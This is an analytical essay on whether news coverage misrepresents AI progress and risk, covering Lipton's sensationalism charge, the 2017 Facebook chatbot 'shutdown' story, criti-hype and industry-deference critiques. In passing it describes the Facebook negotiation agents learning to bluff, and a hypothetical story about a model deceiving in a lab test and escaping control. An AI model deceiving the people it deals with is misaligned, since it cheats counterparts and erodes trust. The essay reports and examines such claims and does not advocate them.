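# Does the press misrepresent AI progress and risk? The charge of sensationalism and the charge that critics dismiss forecasters too vaguely

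## What the dispute is about

For about ten years, researchers, media scholars and forecasters have argued over how well the press covers artificial intelligence (AI). Some complain that reporters exaggerate what the technology can do and how dangerous it is. Others complain that reporters repeat whatever AI companies tell them. People who try to forecast AI object that critics call their work hype without ever saying which claim is wrong. And some readers think the press makes AI sound less capable than it is.

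Until the mid-2010s there was little press coverage of AI to dispute. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022), a study of the German press, describes AI as a niche topic before then. Coverage grew because of deep learning, which trains large neural networks, or layered webs of simple computing units, on large amounts of data. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet became well known for sorting photographs into a thousand categories. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that discussion of AI in the New York Times had risen sharply since 2009, and several later studies found a large increase in press coverage beginning around 2014 to 2016.

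On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone with a web browser. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that media attention to AI rose tenfold over the next six months. Columbia Journalism Review dates the surge to January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine and Google announced its own chatbot.

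The press also gave more coverage to the dangers of AI. Shen (2026) found in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* that articles containing both a term for AI and a term for risk rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. In 2025 the gravest warnings reached a wide audience through "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By September 2026 the subject was mainstream enough that the public-radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to it, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. That month Linehan (2026) complained in an Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

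### Some words that cause trouble

Hype is any claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence for it, whether the claim is about a benefit or a harm. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a paper on quantum computing, uses the word more narrowly for optimistic coverage meant to drum up excitement, which excludes baseless predictions of doom. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) is closer to the wide sense. It defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. It also blames researchers for much of the hype, so hype need not start with a journalist.

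This definition depends on the evidence for a claim, so publishing a wild guess is hype even if the guess later comes true. Sensationalism is the separate fault of choosing or wording a story to excite or frighten readers in a way that makes it less accurate.

Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is intelligence tied to a specific set of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) distinguishes narrow systems by the fact that a person generally has to reprogram them when the task changes slightly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Today's chatbots don't fit either definition well. They write code, translate and pass examinations without reprogramming, but *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on tests built for people, rated the models of its day narrower than an educated adult overall and far ahead on particular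 tasks.

Reporters mostly avoid the problem by writing just "AI". *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, by Kaiser, examined American coverage up to November 2023 and argued that the unqualified term does harm, because readers who grew up with film robots take it to mean AGI when the story is about a chatbot. Kaiser recommends that journalists say whether they mean AGI or a chatbot. That advice was easier to follow in 2023, when no one prominent was claiming that chatbots had become AGI.

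An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) excludes even a conventional world war, since humanity could eventually recover from one. Most of the AI harms in the news, such as fraud, lost jobs or biased software, are therefore not existential risks, however serious they are.

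A forecaster is anyone who publishes a dated or probabilistic claim about what AI will do. This includes the head of an AI company who names a year and an academic who answers a survey. The claim that AI will change everything is not a forecast, because no future event could show it to be wrong.

### Error, bias and misled readers

Critics of the press often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that particular stories contain errors, that the errors lean one way, and that the stories mislead the public.

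A hypothetical example shows the difference between the first two. Suppose 30 of 100 stories about AI progress are wrong. If 15 overstate AI's capabilities and 15 understate them, the press is careless but not biased. If 27 overstate them and 3 understate them, the press is biased, and the phrase "systematic misrepresentation" fits. Because the error rate is 30% in both cases, neither a critic who shows only that many stories are wrong nor a defender who shows that most are right has settled whether the press is biased.

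If a coin toss decided whether each error was an exaggeration or an understatement, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would occur about once in 120,000 tries. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur more than a third of the time, so finding 18 exaggerations and 12 understatements would be no grounds for an accusation. The size of the errors also matters, since 15 wild exaggerations do not cancel out 15 slight understatements.

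How the critic found the stories also matters. A collection of 27 bad headlines is weak evidence of how common bad stories are if nobody counted the stories left out. If the number of stories rises tenfold while the error rate stays at 30%, there will be ten times as many bad stories to collect, even though reporting is no less accurate than before.

An article's tone also doesn't show whether it is accurate. A gloomy article may correctly report a real failure, so a count of gloomy articles is not a count of errors. The gloom may also have little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that North American stories about AI were the most cautionary. But it estimated that only 33% of the North American outlets' AI stories were negative in sentiment, compared with 41% of their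 stories on other subjects.

Biased coverage does not necessarily give readers false beliefs, because they may discount what they read or skip it. A press that is unbiased overall can still mislead many people, because errors in opposite directions cancel only for someone who reads widely, and a person who sees three stories a month may see three inaccurate ones. The press can also mislead without printing a false story, for example by publishing a hundred true reports of chatbots failing and none of chatbots succeeding.

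Claims about readers need evidence from readers, and that evidence is easy to misinterpret. Kaiser found it unsurprising, given decades of fiction about AI, that more than half of Americans were concerned about AI while only 18% had used tools like ChatGPT. But people can have sound reasons to worry about a technology they have never used, such as nuclear weapons. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* uses a better design, surveying the same people several times and linking their answers to an analysis of the ChatGPT news they could have seen.

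### Four ways to be wrong

The example so far has used one scale, from too low to too high. Judging AI coverage requires two, one for progress and one for risk, because a story can misrepresent either or both. The cases below are invented.

| | Progress | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | A robot folds one shirt in a staged demonstration, and the story announces that robots can do housework. | A model gives a deceptive answer in a laboratory test, and the story announces that AI is plotting to escape. |
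| Understated | A story lists things chatbots cannot do, based on a test of a model two years out of date. | A hospital buys a diagnostic tool, and the story prints the seller's accuracy figure and leaves out known failures. |

One outlet can make all four mistakes in a week if its business desk works from company announcements, a feature writer works from a doomsday scenario, and neither checks the other's copy. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites early research that found British headlines about generative AI swinging between promises to solve social problems and warnings of imminent danger.

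A single article can also exaggerate both progress and risk. Many of the dangers that people attribute to AI depend on how capable it is, so a reporter who exaggerates its capability will tend to exaggerate the danger too. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (September 2026), the technology writer Karl Bode charged that reporters had spent weeks telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. If that is a fair description of the coverage, the claim about awareness overstates progress and the claim about killing everyone overstates risk.

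The word "risk" covers more than one kind of danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates risks that people can already observe, such as lost jobs and the concentration of power, from speculative ones, such as a superintelligence that escapes human control. A newspaper that gave its front page to the speculative risks and ignored the observable ones could be overstating the former and understating the latter.

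This makes bias harder to measure than the first example suggested. Suppose a study finds 60 errors. On progress, 27 are too high and 3 too low; on risk, 3 are too high and 27 too low. Together, 30 are too high and 30 too low, which looks unbiased, but 54 of the 60 errors make the product look better or safer than it is. To find out which way the press leans, errors about progress and errors about risk have to be counted separately.

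### Wrong by what standard?

To call a story wrong, a critic has to know what is right. That can be hard even when the story is about what an AI system can do now and the system can be tested. The ARC-AGI-3 test, for example, puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. A headline with either number would be accurate, but the two would give readers very different impressions of the model.

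The term "AGI" makes the dispute harder to settle because people define it differently. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim about the systems of 2024 and 2025 against six approaches to defining the term. The claim passed under one, which looks at performance on tasks, and failed under three. Under a fifth it was undecided for lack of evidence about replaced workers, and under the last the question had no yes-or-no answer. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers. Nobody can judge whether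 "AGI has arrived" is true without a definition, so the fair complaint about a reporter who prints the claim is that the reporter did not ask for one.

Forecasts are even harder to check, because their outcomes aren't known until later. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median expert expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, with a 10% chance of them by 2027. If such machines appeared in 2027, the experts would be surprised but not refuted, since they had allowed a one in ten chance of it. A single outcome almost never shows that a probability was plainly wrong. One can instead check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, but that requires many forecasts that have already come due.

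Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction. Bostrom remarks in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on it, since the bettor could never collect. Survival would also settle little, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% already thinks it probably won't happen by then.

Bostrom judges a warning by what people knew when they gave it. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because nobody could yet rule it out and people can only act on the knowledge they have. This seems the right standard for warnings about AI, and it matches a definition of hype based on evidence. But experts disagree about what the present evidence on AI supports, so any verdict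 on the press will be disputed too.

### The four positions

The sensationalism charge is that journalists who do not understand AI exaggerate its powers and dangers because such stories attract readers. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton made this charge in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a 2017 post on the blog Approximately Correct. The charge of deference to industry is that reporters take companies' claims at face value. Some who make this charge, such as Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, count warnings of extinction among the claims that help sell the product. The charge of vague dismissal is that critics reject forecasts without naming an author, a claim or a faulty step in the argument. The charge of underrating is that news stories describe AI systems as weaker than the current evidence shows.

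These positions are more compatible than the tone of the argument suggests. A newspaper can repeat a company's boasts in one story and exaggerate the dangers of AI in another, and critics can be right that a forecast is hype without giving a reason. The positions conflict directly over progress. Those who allege sensationalism or deference think that coverage as a whole makes AI sound more capable than it is, while those who allege underrating think it makes AI sound less capable than it is.

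## The charge of sensationalism: Lipton and the researchers who agree

In March 2017 Zachary Lipton was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California San Diego. More than 300 students had enrolled in his department's graduate courses on recommender systems and neural networks, and people were searching Google for machine learning nearly five times as often as they had five years earlier. Lipton thought the field had earned much of this attention, because computers had become far better at recognising images and speech, but he worried about what the newcomers were reading.

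In "The AI Misinformation Epidemic", which he posted on Approximately Correct, Lipton explained bad coverage in terms of supply and demand. Demand for stories about AI had risen sharply among people who knew that something important was happening but had no concrete idea what. Supply had not kept up, because few academics had the desire or talent to write for the public and few journalists knew enough to report the work faithfully. Lipton wrote that "charlatans" had filled the gap, along with professional journalists who could write but didn't understand the subject well enough.

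Lipton's evidence that such stories attract readers came from blogging for KDnuggets, a data-science site, where articles about deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as other articles. This is one writer's recollection of one site, and it compares articles on different subjects. To show that readers reward exaggeration, he would have had to compare lurid articles about deep learning with sober ones. The larger audience does explain why people who knew little about deep learning began to write about it. That would produce plenty of mistakes, but mistakes made out of ignorance can understate as well as overstate.

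Lipton listed three things that had convinced him something was wrong. Companies that should have known better, including IBM, had published lists of "AI influencers" made up mostly of people who, as far as he could tell, had contributed nothing to AI. Educated people who learned what he did for a living kept asking him about the Singularity, a predicted upheaval in technology that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised and that Lipton called "quasi-religious". And newspapers and magazines of record were covering machine learning more, but not much better. This third item restates the charge. The influencer lists can be checked, though Lipton named no one on them. The questions about the Singularity show what people had heard of, but they could have learned about it from Kurzweil's books rather than from the press.

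Lipton attacked only one article by name, Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair piece about Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. He called it "a masterclass in low-quality, opportunistic journalism". When a reader asked what was wrong with it, he said that Dowd had presented progress in AI as the work of a few big personalities, had not separated science from prophecy, and had told readers nothing about what machine learning does or how it might affect them. The reader replied that the article was never meant to explain those effects. Lipton objected to what Dowd selected and emphasized, and did not identify a false sentence in the article. Such choices can mislead readers badly, but that is much harder to prove than an error.

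### The posts he promised

Lipton found the subject too large for a single post, so he announced four more:

- "The Influencer Industry", on experts who owe their standing to social media and flattering talks
- "The Prophets (Profits?) of Futurism", on untestable ideas such as the Singularity, which he thought the press wrongly seated beside more sober views
- "The Failure of the Press", on the mistakes reporters keep making
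- "The Perils of Misinformation", on the damage to a democracy whose voters and politicians don't understand the technology they have to regulate

He had already picked out some common mistakes for the third post. Reporters fail to distinguish real technology from fictional technology, overstate how much neural networks resemble brains, and offer expert opinions without having the expertise. These are the most useful lines in the post because a reader can check an article against them.

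By April 2017 Lipton had published a follow-up on Approximately Correct that clarified parts of the outline. The same month, under the heading "Press Failure", he criticized a Guardian documentary about Erica, a humanlike Japanese robot. He discussed the influencers again in a talk at a technology conference in September 2018. According to TechTarget's *Current state of AI is poorly understood by the public*, he said that people with little technical skill were using the excitement about AI to promote themselves, and he faulted researchers as well as journalists for explaining the field badly.

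### What his readers drew out of him

The post drew more than eighty comments, and Lipton often made the charge more clearly in his replies than in the post. Several readers objected that he had offered few specifics. One said he was exaggerating the problem, since journalists consistently distinguished narrow AI from general AI and no other distinction mattered. Lipton replied that misinformation far outweighed good coverage and that "the majority of the coverage is rubbish". He made exceptions for Jack Clark, formerly of Bloomberg, and Katyanna Quach of The Register, and he thought Cade Metz of Wired had improved.

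Lipton did not count stories to arrive at that majority. He read a great deal about AI and could judge it better than most people, so his impression deserves some weight. But a specialist notices and remembers the articles that annoy him, and other people send him the worst ones, so this claim, the most sweeping part of his charge, has the least support.

He compared the situation to the years before the financial crisis, when reporters failed to cover the market in derivatives, the complex contracts that helped bring down the banks, and then struggled to explain what had happened. He thought both fields were difficult, and that people who understood them could earn far more by working in them than by writing about them. That is a plausible reason for a shortage of good reporters. But the comparison is awkward as an argument about sensationalism, because the financial press had warned too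 little. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could use it to argue that reporters are again missing a disaster.

A commenter from another profession offered a different explanation. He wrote that most journalists are generalists, and that experts in law, medicine and economics had long ago resigned themselves to seeing their subjects misreported. In his view, AI researchers were noticing the problem only because the press had just begun to write about them. If he was right, the problem isn't specific to AI, and an editor who wanted better AI coverage would need to improve reporting across the whole newsroom.

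Lipton's argument about harm would still hold despite this objection. He had pointed out in the post that newspapers also print cartoonish accounts of string theory, but that these do little harm because string theory, unlike machine learning, doesn't affect jobs or free speech. Another commenter, who had worked in AI decades earlier, called the new generation whiny and said that researchers had earned this treatment by breaking their own promises. Lipton answered that bad coverage hurt the public, not researchers. In the short run it helped researchers by raising salaries and drawing professors into industry, which opened university posts to younger people. He argued that misinformation had mattered less during earlier waves of enthusiasm because machine learning was not yet driving cars or choosing people's news.

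### The bots that Facebook did not shut down

Four months after the post, newspapers around the world ran a story about two chatbots arguing over balls, and the story fitted Lipton's description almost perfectly.

The research behind it was modest. In *Deal or No Deal*, a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs to negotiate. Two players had to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each player had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

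Suppose the pile holds two books, a hat and three balls. For Alice, each ball is worth 3 points, the hat 1 and the books nothing. For Bob, each book is worth 3 points, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. If Alice takes the balls and Bob takes the rest, she scores 9 and he scores 10. But if Alice pretends to want the books and then gives them up in exchange for the hat, she scores 10 and he scores 6.

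Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. To fix this, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model bargained with another model about four thousand times, and after each negotiation the training made the words that had led to a good score more likely. They also tried a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before each message, the program drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

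The strange language came from reinforcement learning, which scored the models on who got which items and not on grammar. When both models keep changing, each can adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and the pair can drift away from English. Lewis and colleagues saw this happen, so they froze one of the models, which had been trained to imitate people. Odd phrasing is likely to confuse a fixed partner like this and lose the other model points, which keeps that model fairly close to English. The researchers also mixed in more training on human conversations. They explained the problem in a couple of sentences in a technical paper.

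Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017 and mentioned in passing that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". The first reaction was wonder. Within two days, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared an Atlantic article in which Adrienne LaFrance called the line "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". Some reporting was also careful. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a linguist wrote that a journalist had sent him "sensible questions", starting with whether the exchange counted as language, and had printed most of his answers.

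On 14 July Co.Design, a site belonging to the magazine Fast Company, published a longer article with a sample of the dialogue, including Alice's line "balls have zero to me to me to me". Slashdot, in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, quoted Co.Design's summary that the researchers realised their bots were chattering in a new language and "then they stopped it". This was true in the sense that they had changed the training, but it was easy to misread.

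The next day Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and ten days later he quarrelled publicly with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg about it. The fact-checking site Snopes linked the "creepy chatbot" stories that followed to Musk's warning. The fullest account of how they spread is Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017), by the fact-checkers at BOOM. The website Inquisitr published a version on 29 July that likened the bots to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Tech Times ran the story the next day. The Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian press took the story from IANS.

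By 1 August the Independent had reported that Facebook's robots had been "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". The International Business Times asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. Britain's Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017).

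The phrase "their own language" came from Facebook, so reporters are not solely to blame for it. The false part was the alarmed shutdown. IANS placed the incident a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, which cannot be right because Lewis and colleagues had already published both the problem and the remedy in June. A Facebook spokesperson gave eWEEK a more ordinary reason for its article *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, saying that a private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Netimperative printed his argument that changing an experiment's settings is not shutting down AI, because otherwise every researcher who stops a program would be shutting down AI.

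Lipton told The Register that the bots were statistical models, like those a phone uses to transcribe speech, and "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student then interning at OpenAI, added that programs which have to cooperate often develop a kind of Morse code because their tasks are so limited. Some of the corrections were also imprecise. The Register wrote that Facebook had fixed a software bug, and Business Standard ran an IANS report of Batra's complaint under the headline *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. The bots had learned to pursue good deals because the training rewarded them, so nothing had malfunctioned.

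The Hindu's handling of the story is more informative than the headlines, because two groups of its editors made opposite decisions. The features section, Metroplus, printed the story on 1 August, partly because of the row between Musk and Zuckerberg. The editors of the main section rejected it. The paper's readers' editor later explained that they had asked who the primary source was, which experts the agency had interviewed and what the technical development had been. They found that the agency was summarising another website's report. Within twelve hours other reporters had begun to publish the real story.

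Lipton blamed bad coverage on a shortage of journalists with technical strength, which doesn't fit this case well. A reporter can ask where a story came from without understanding reinforcement learning, and the main section's editors avoided the mistake through ordinary newsroom habits. At least here, reporters copied one another without checking, and the subject was frightening enough to make the copying worthwhile.

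The bots story shows in detail how a false story about AI can spread, but we can't tell from a notorious example how common such stories are.

### What researchers contribute

Lipton conceded in his replies that academics share the blame. Several times, he had watched a researcher who would never show off in a formal paper start a company with a name like "BrainMind" and decorate it with pictures of neurons. He didn't think this excused the press, any more than bankers' guilt excused the television pundits who had cheered them on.

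A year later, in 2018, Lipton criticized his own profession in much more detail. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, he and Steinhardt warned that flaws in research papers "could mislead the public and stymie future research". They described four patterns. Researchers present speculation as explanation. They fail to identify what caused an improvement, for instance by crediting a new design when the gain came from careful tuning of the settings. They use mathematics to impress readers. And they misuse language, by choosing technical terms with flattering everyday meanings or by stretching established terms to cover something new. Lipton and Steinhardt included their own work among the examples of the first pattern.

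Not all of these patterns reach newspaper readers. Superfluous equations mostly stay in the journals. A misidentified cause can reach the public when a press office credits a new design with a record score. Loaded language reaches the public most easily, because a reporter can copy a word without understanding the method behind it.

In the negotiation paper, for example, Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", and noted that deceit requires a person to imagine what someone else believes and that children learn it late. Facebook's announcement went further and described chatbots that build "mental models" of the people they talk to. But in dialogue rollouts, the program samples possible continuations of a conversation, adds up points and picks a message, without a separate representation of anyone's beliefs. People in the training data were mostly honest, so the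 model was unlikely to write a bluff, but bluffing could lead to a good score, and the planning method selected it for that reason.

The word "deceive" is defensible. An agent that pretends to be interested in the books to win the hat is doing what a human bluffer does, and a partner who believes it loses just as many points as they would to a human. The comparison with child development is harder to defend, since it encourages readers to think that the program learns to deceive in the same way a child does. A reporter who concluded that Facebook had built a scheming machine would have misread the experiment, but the researchers would be partly responsible.

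*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* is far more specific than Lipton's blog post but has the same limitation. It says that the four patterns "appear to us to be trending" and supports this with examples from named papers. The examples show that the patterns exist in well-known work, but not that they were becoming more common.

A year later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus borrowed Lipton's metaphor in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, which argued that the media are tempted to report every small advance as a triumph that will soon change the world. He examined reports that a neural network had solved the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity. "Solved" was much too strong a word, because the network had learned to approximate answers to a simplified version of the problem from examples that a conventional program had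 calculated. Marcus also admitted that the press sometimes underplays advances, and gave the example of the transistor, which got little attention when it first appeared.

### Eighteen ways to get it wrong

Lipton had promised to distil the common mistakes of AI reporting, but the most thorough attempt came from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. They read more than fifty news articles about AI from major publications and published *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* in September 2022. Some of the pitfalls involve comparing software to people, such as writing as though a program acted on its own initiative or illustrating an article with a picture of a robot. Others include exaggerating progress, relying heavily on company spokespeople, and leaving out limitations.

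The list is easy to apply to the Forbes headline "Facebook AI Creates Its Own Language In Creepy Preview Of Our Potential Future". The first half attributes agency to the program, because "creates" suggests intention, when there was only a scoring rule that ignored grammar. The second half makes an unjustified claim about future progress, since nothing in the experiment indicated what later systems would do. A more accurate headline might have been "Chatbots drift away from English when nothing rewards them for using it", but far fewer people would have clicked on it.

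Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against repeating a company's promotional language, and Facebook's announcement contained plenty of it. Facebook wrote, for example, that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". A reporter could instead write that the program simulates several conversations and picks the message that scores best.

Another pitfall is reporting performance without the necessary caveats. Facebook wrote that the performance of its best agent "matched that of human negotiators." This is defensible, since the agent averaged 4.6 points and its human opponents averaged 4.2. But the agent and its human partners reached a deal in only 57% of negotiations, whereas people bargaining with one another reached one in 80%. An agent that used the planning method without reinforcement learning made more deals and earned more points, 5.2 on average, though its human opponents did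 slightly better, with 5.4. A reader who knew all this would probably see Facebook's best agent as a stubborn bargainer that often ends up with nothing.

However, nearly all eighteen pitfalls are ways of making AI sound more impressive than it is, so the list can help show that an article exaggerates, but not whether the press as a whole overstates or understates AI's abilities. Each pitfall also counts as a fault under the list regardless of the facts. Comparing software with human skills was often misleading in 2017, but it is sometimes the most accurate way to describe a system that performs a task as well as people do.

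### Who does the exaggerating?

By 2018 Lipton was spreading the blame more widely. *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018), MIT Technology Review's report on his conference talk that September, mainly blames opportunists who make inflated claims about their products, and calls the media "complicit" because they don't separate real advances from publicity. "Policymakers don't read the scientific literature," he told the audience, "but they do read the clickbait that goes around." He worried that people would trust software that drives cars or diagnoses patients too much. The remark about policymakers is plausible, but he offered no evidence that any particular article had led to a bad decision.

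The same report mentions Michael Jordan, an eminent machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, as another academic raising the alarm. Jordan had complained that people use "AI" as "an intellectual wildcard", which makes it harder to think about what the technology will do. His complaint supports Lipton's view of public discussion, but it is not a finding about journalists, since executives and researchers use the word just as loosely.

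Lipton had already blamed part of the trouble on large corporate laboratories when he spoke to The Register about the Facebook bots. He said they were promoting their results in a way that most scientists would once have found unbecoming. Facebook had just advertised for an editor to run "editorial strategy and campaigns" about its advances in AI, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were publishing articles of their own. Lipton thought the writers might be clever and well-meaning, but that they produced work with "the look and feel of journalism" and made little or no attempt to be sceptical of the companies that paid for it.

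Nine years later, Bode made this his main charge. He accepted that rushing half-finished AI into use could kill large numbers of people, but he thought the technology industry had persuaded the press to write about an imaginary danger instead.

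## The charge that the press repeats what AI companies want said

Lipton thought reporters got AI wrong mainly because they didn't understand it. Bode complains that they let the companies selling the technology decide what the story is. A reporter who understands the technology well could still do that, so if Bode is right, training reporters in machine learning won't fix the problem.

Reporters' ignorance alone need not bias coverage, but widespread deference to AI companies would, because deferential reporters tend to err in the companies' favour. Deference is also hard to catch, because a sentence such as "The company says its new model outperforms doctors" is true as long as the company said it, even if the model does not outperform doctors.

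Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this charge in an interview with The Markup. The press "is supposed to be a check to power", she said, and when it adds to the power Silicon Valley already has, no checks are left. She was criticising a New York Times article about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write by predicting the next word. The linguist Emily Bender had written a point-by-point reply to the same article. The article's author, Steven Johnson, answered that taking these models seriously is not just hype.

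Johnson's answer shows why deference is hard to prove. A reporter who investigates a company's claim and finds it true will print much the same thing as one who copied the press release. Researchers can count how often journalists quote industry sources, but an often-quoted executive may still be right. To prove deference, a critic has to show that the reporter didn't check the claim, or that checking would have changed the story.

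### Criti-hype

The charge also covers some of the technology's fiercest critics. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and presents them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps "flogging to investors". Meta would like investors to believe that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch as a warning.

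Suppose a firm sells cameras that it says can read employees' moods, and a campaigner condemns them as the end of privacy at work. A newspaper quotes both. Readers take the agreement between the firm and its opponent as confirmation that the cameras work, although neither side has tested one.

A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to warnings about an AGI that "fires all the nukes or turns us all into paperclips". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, extend it to people who protest against AI altogether. They argue that "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent thing, so protesters who treat it as a single agent unintentionally reinforce the companies' hype and power.

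But a warning is criti-hype only if the company's claim is inflated. If the cameras can read moods, the campaigner is right to object and the newspaper has told its readers something true and important. A warning can flatter a company and still be true, so somebody has to test the cameras to know whether this one is criti-hype.

### The case in "The AI Con"

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that claims about AI are inflated and that the industry is selling the public something that doesn't exist. According to Phillips's summary in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the book describes AI as an elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up. Bender, Gebru and others had earlier called such a program a "stochastic parrot", because it pieces words together from statistical patterns without understanding them. People credit such programs with a mind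 because it is hard to read fluent language without imagining someone behind it.

The book distinguishes "boosters", who promise wonders, from "doomers", who fear catastrophe. According to a review in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna think the doomers add to the hype, because they exaggerate the industry's importance and ignore the harm it already does to people and the planet.

The two also argue that hype is as old as the field. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the name to a grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. In an extract from the book, Bender and Hanna add that McCarthy wanted a name that would exclude Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of cybernetics. The term therefore began as a way to raise money and set the field apart from Wiener's, which is a good reason to distrust it but doesn't help anyone judge whether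 a particular claim made in 2026 is exaggerated.

A more serious weakness of the autocomplete argument is that it describes how a language model produces its answers, while the dispute with the companies is about how good those answers are. A program that predicts the words of a correct proof has produced a correct proof, whether or not it understands anything. Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024, when models did this much less often.

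### What a warning of extinction might sell

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gives the most careful version of the claim that warnings of doom advertise AI. He notes that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others were already calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested since. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are now considering trillion-dollar share offerings. He argues that companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. He suggests that customers, too, may assume that software able to destroy civilisation can handle their emails.

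Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and allows that the risks may be real. These concessions make his argument hard to deny, but they also limit it. If a warning can be sincere, true and good for business at once, we can't establish whether it is true by showing that it is good for business.

Talk of extinction may not even be good for business. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. He studied more than seventy television commercials for it and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials promote AI for tasks such as organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If the prospect of extinction sold chatbots to the public, advertisers would presumably use it. The idea that it attracts investors is more plausible, because they are buying a share of whatever the technology becomes.

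Other critics think the companies want friendly rules more than sales. In an interview with the broadcaster Amy Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Gebru accused them of "a ploy for regulatory capture", which means gaining control of their regulators. She would rather see courts hold the companies liable under existing laws. Stoller argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the machines.

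This version is easier to test, because one can look at which rules the warnings lead to. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. A company that raised the alarm to get gentle regulation would not want that bill. But companies and politicians may use the same public alarm for opposite ends, so Stoller could be right about the companies even if AI is as dangerous as Sanders says.

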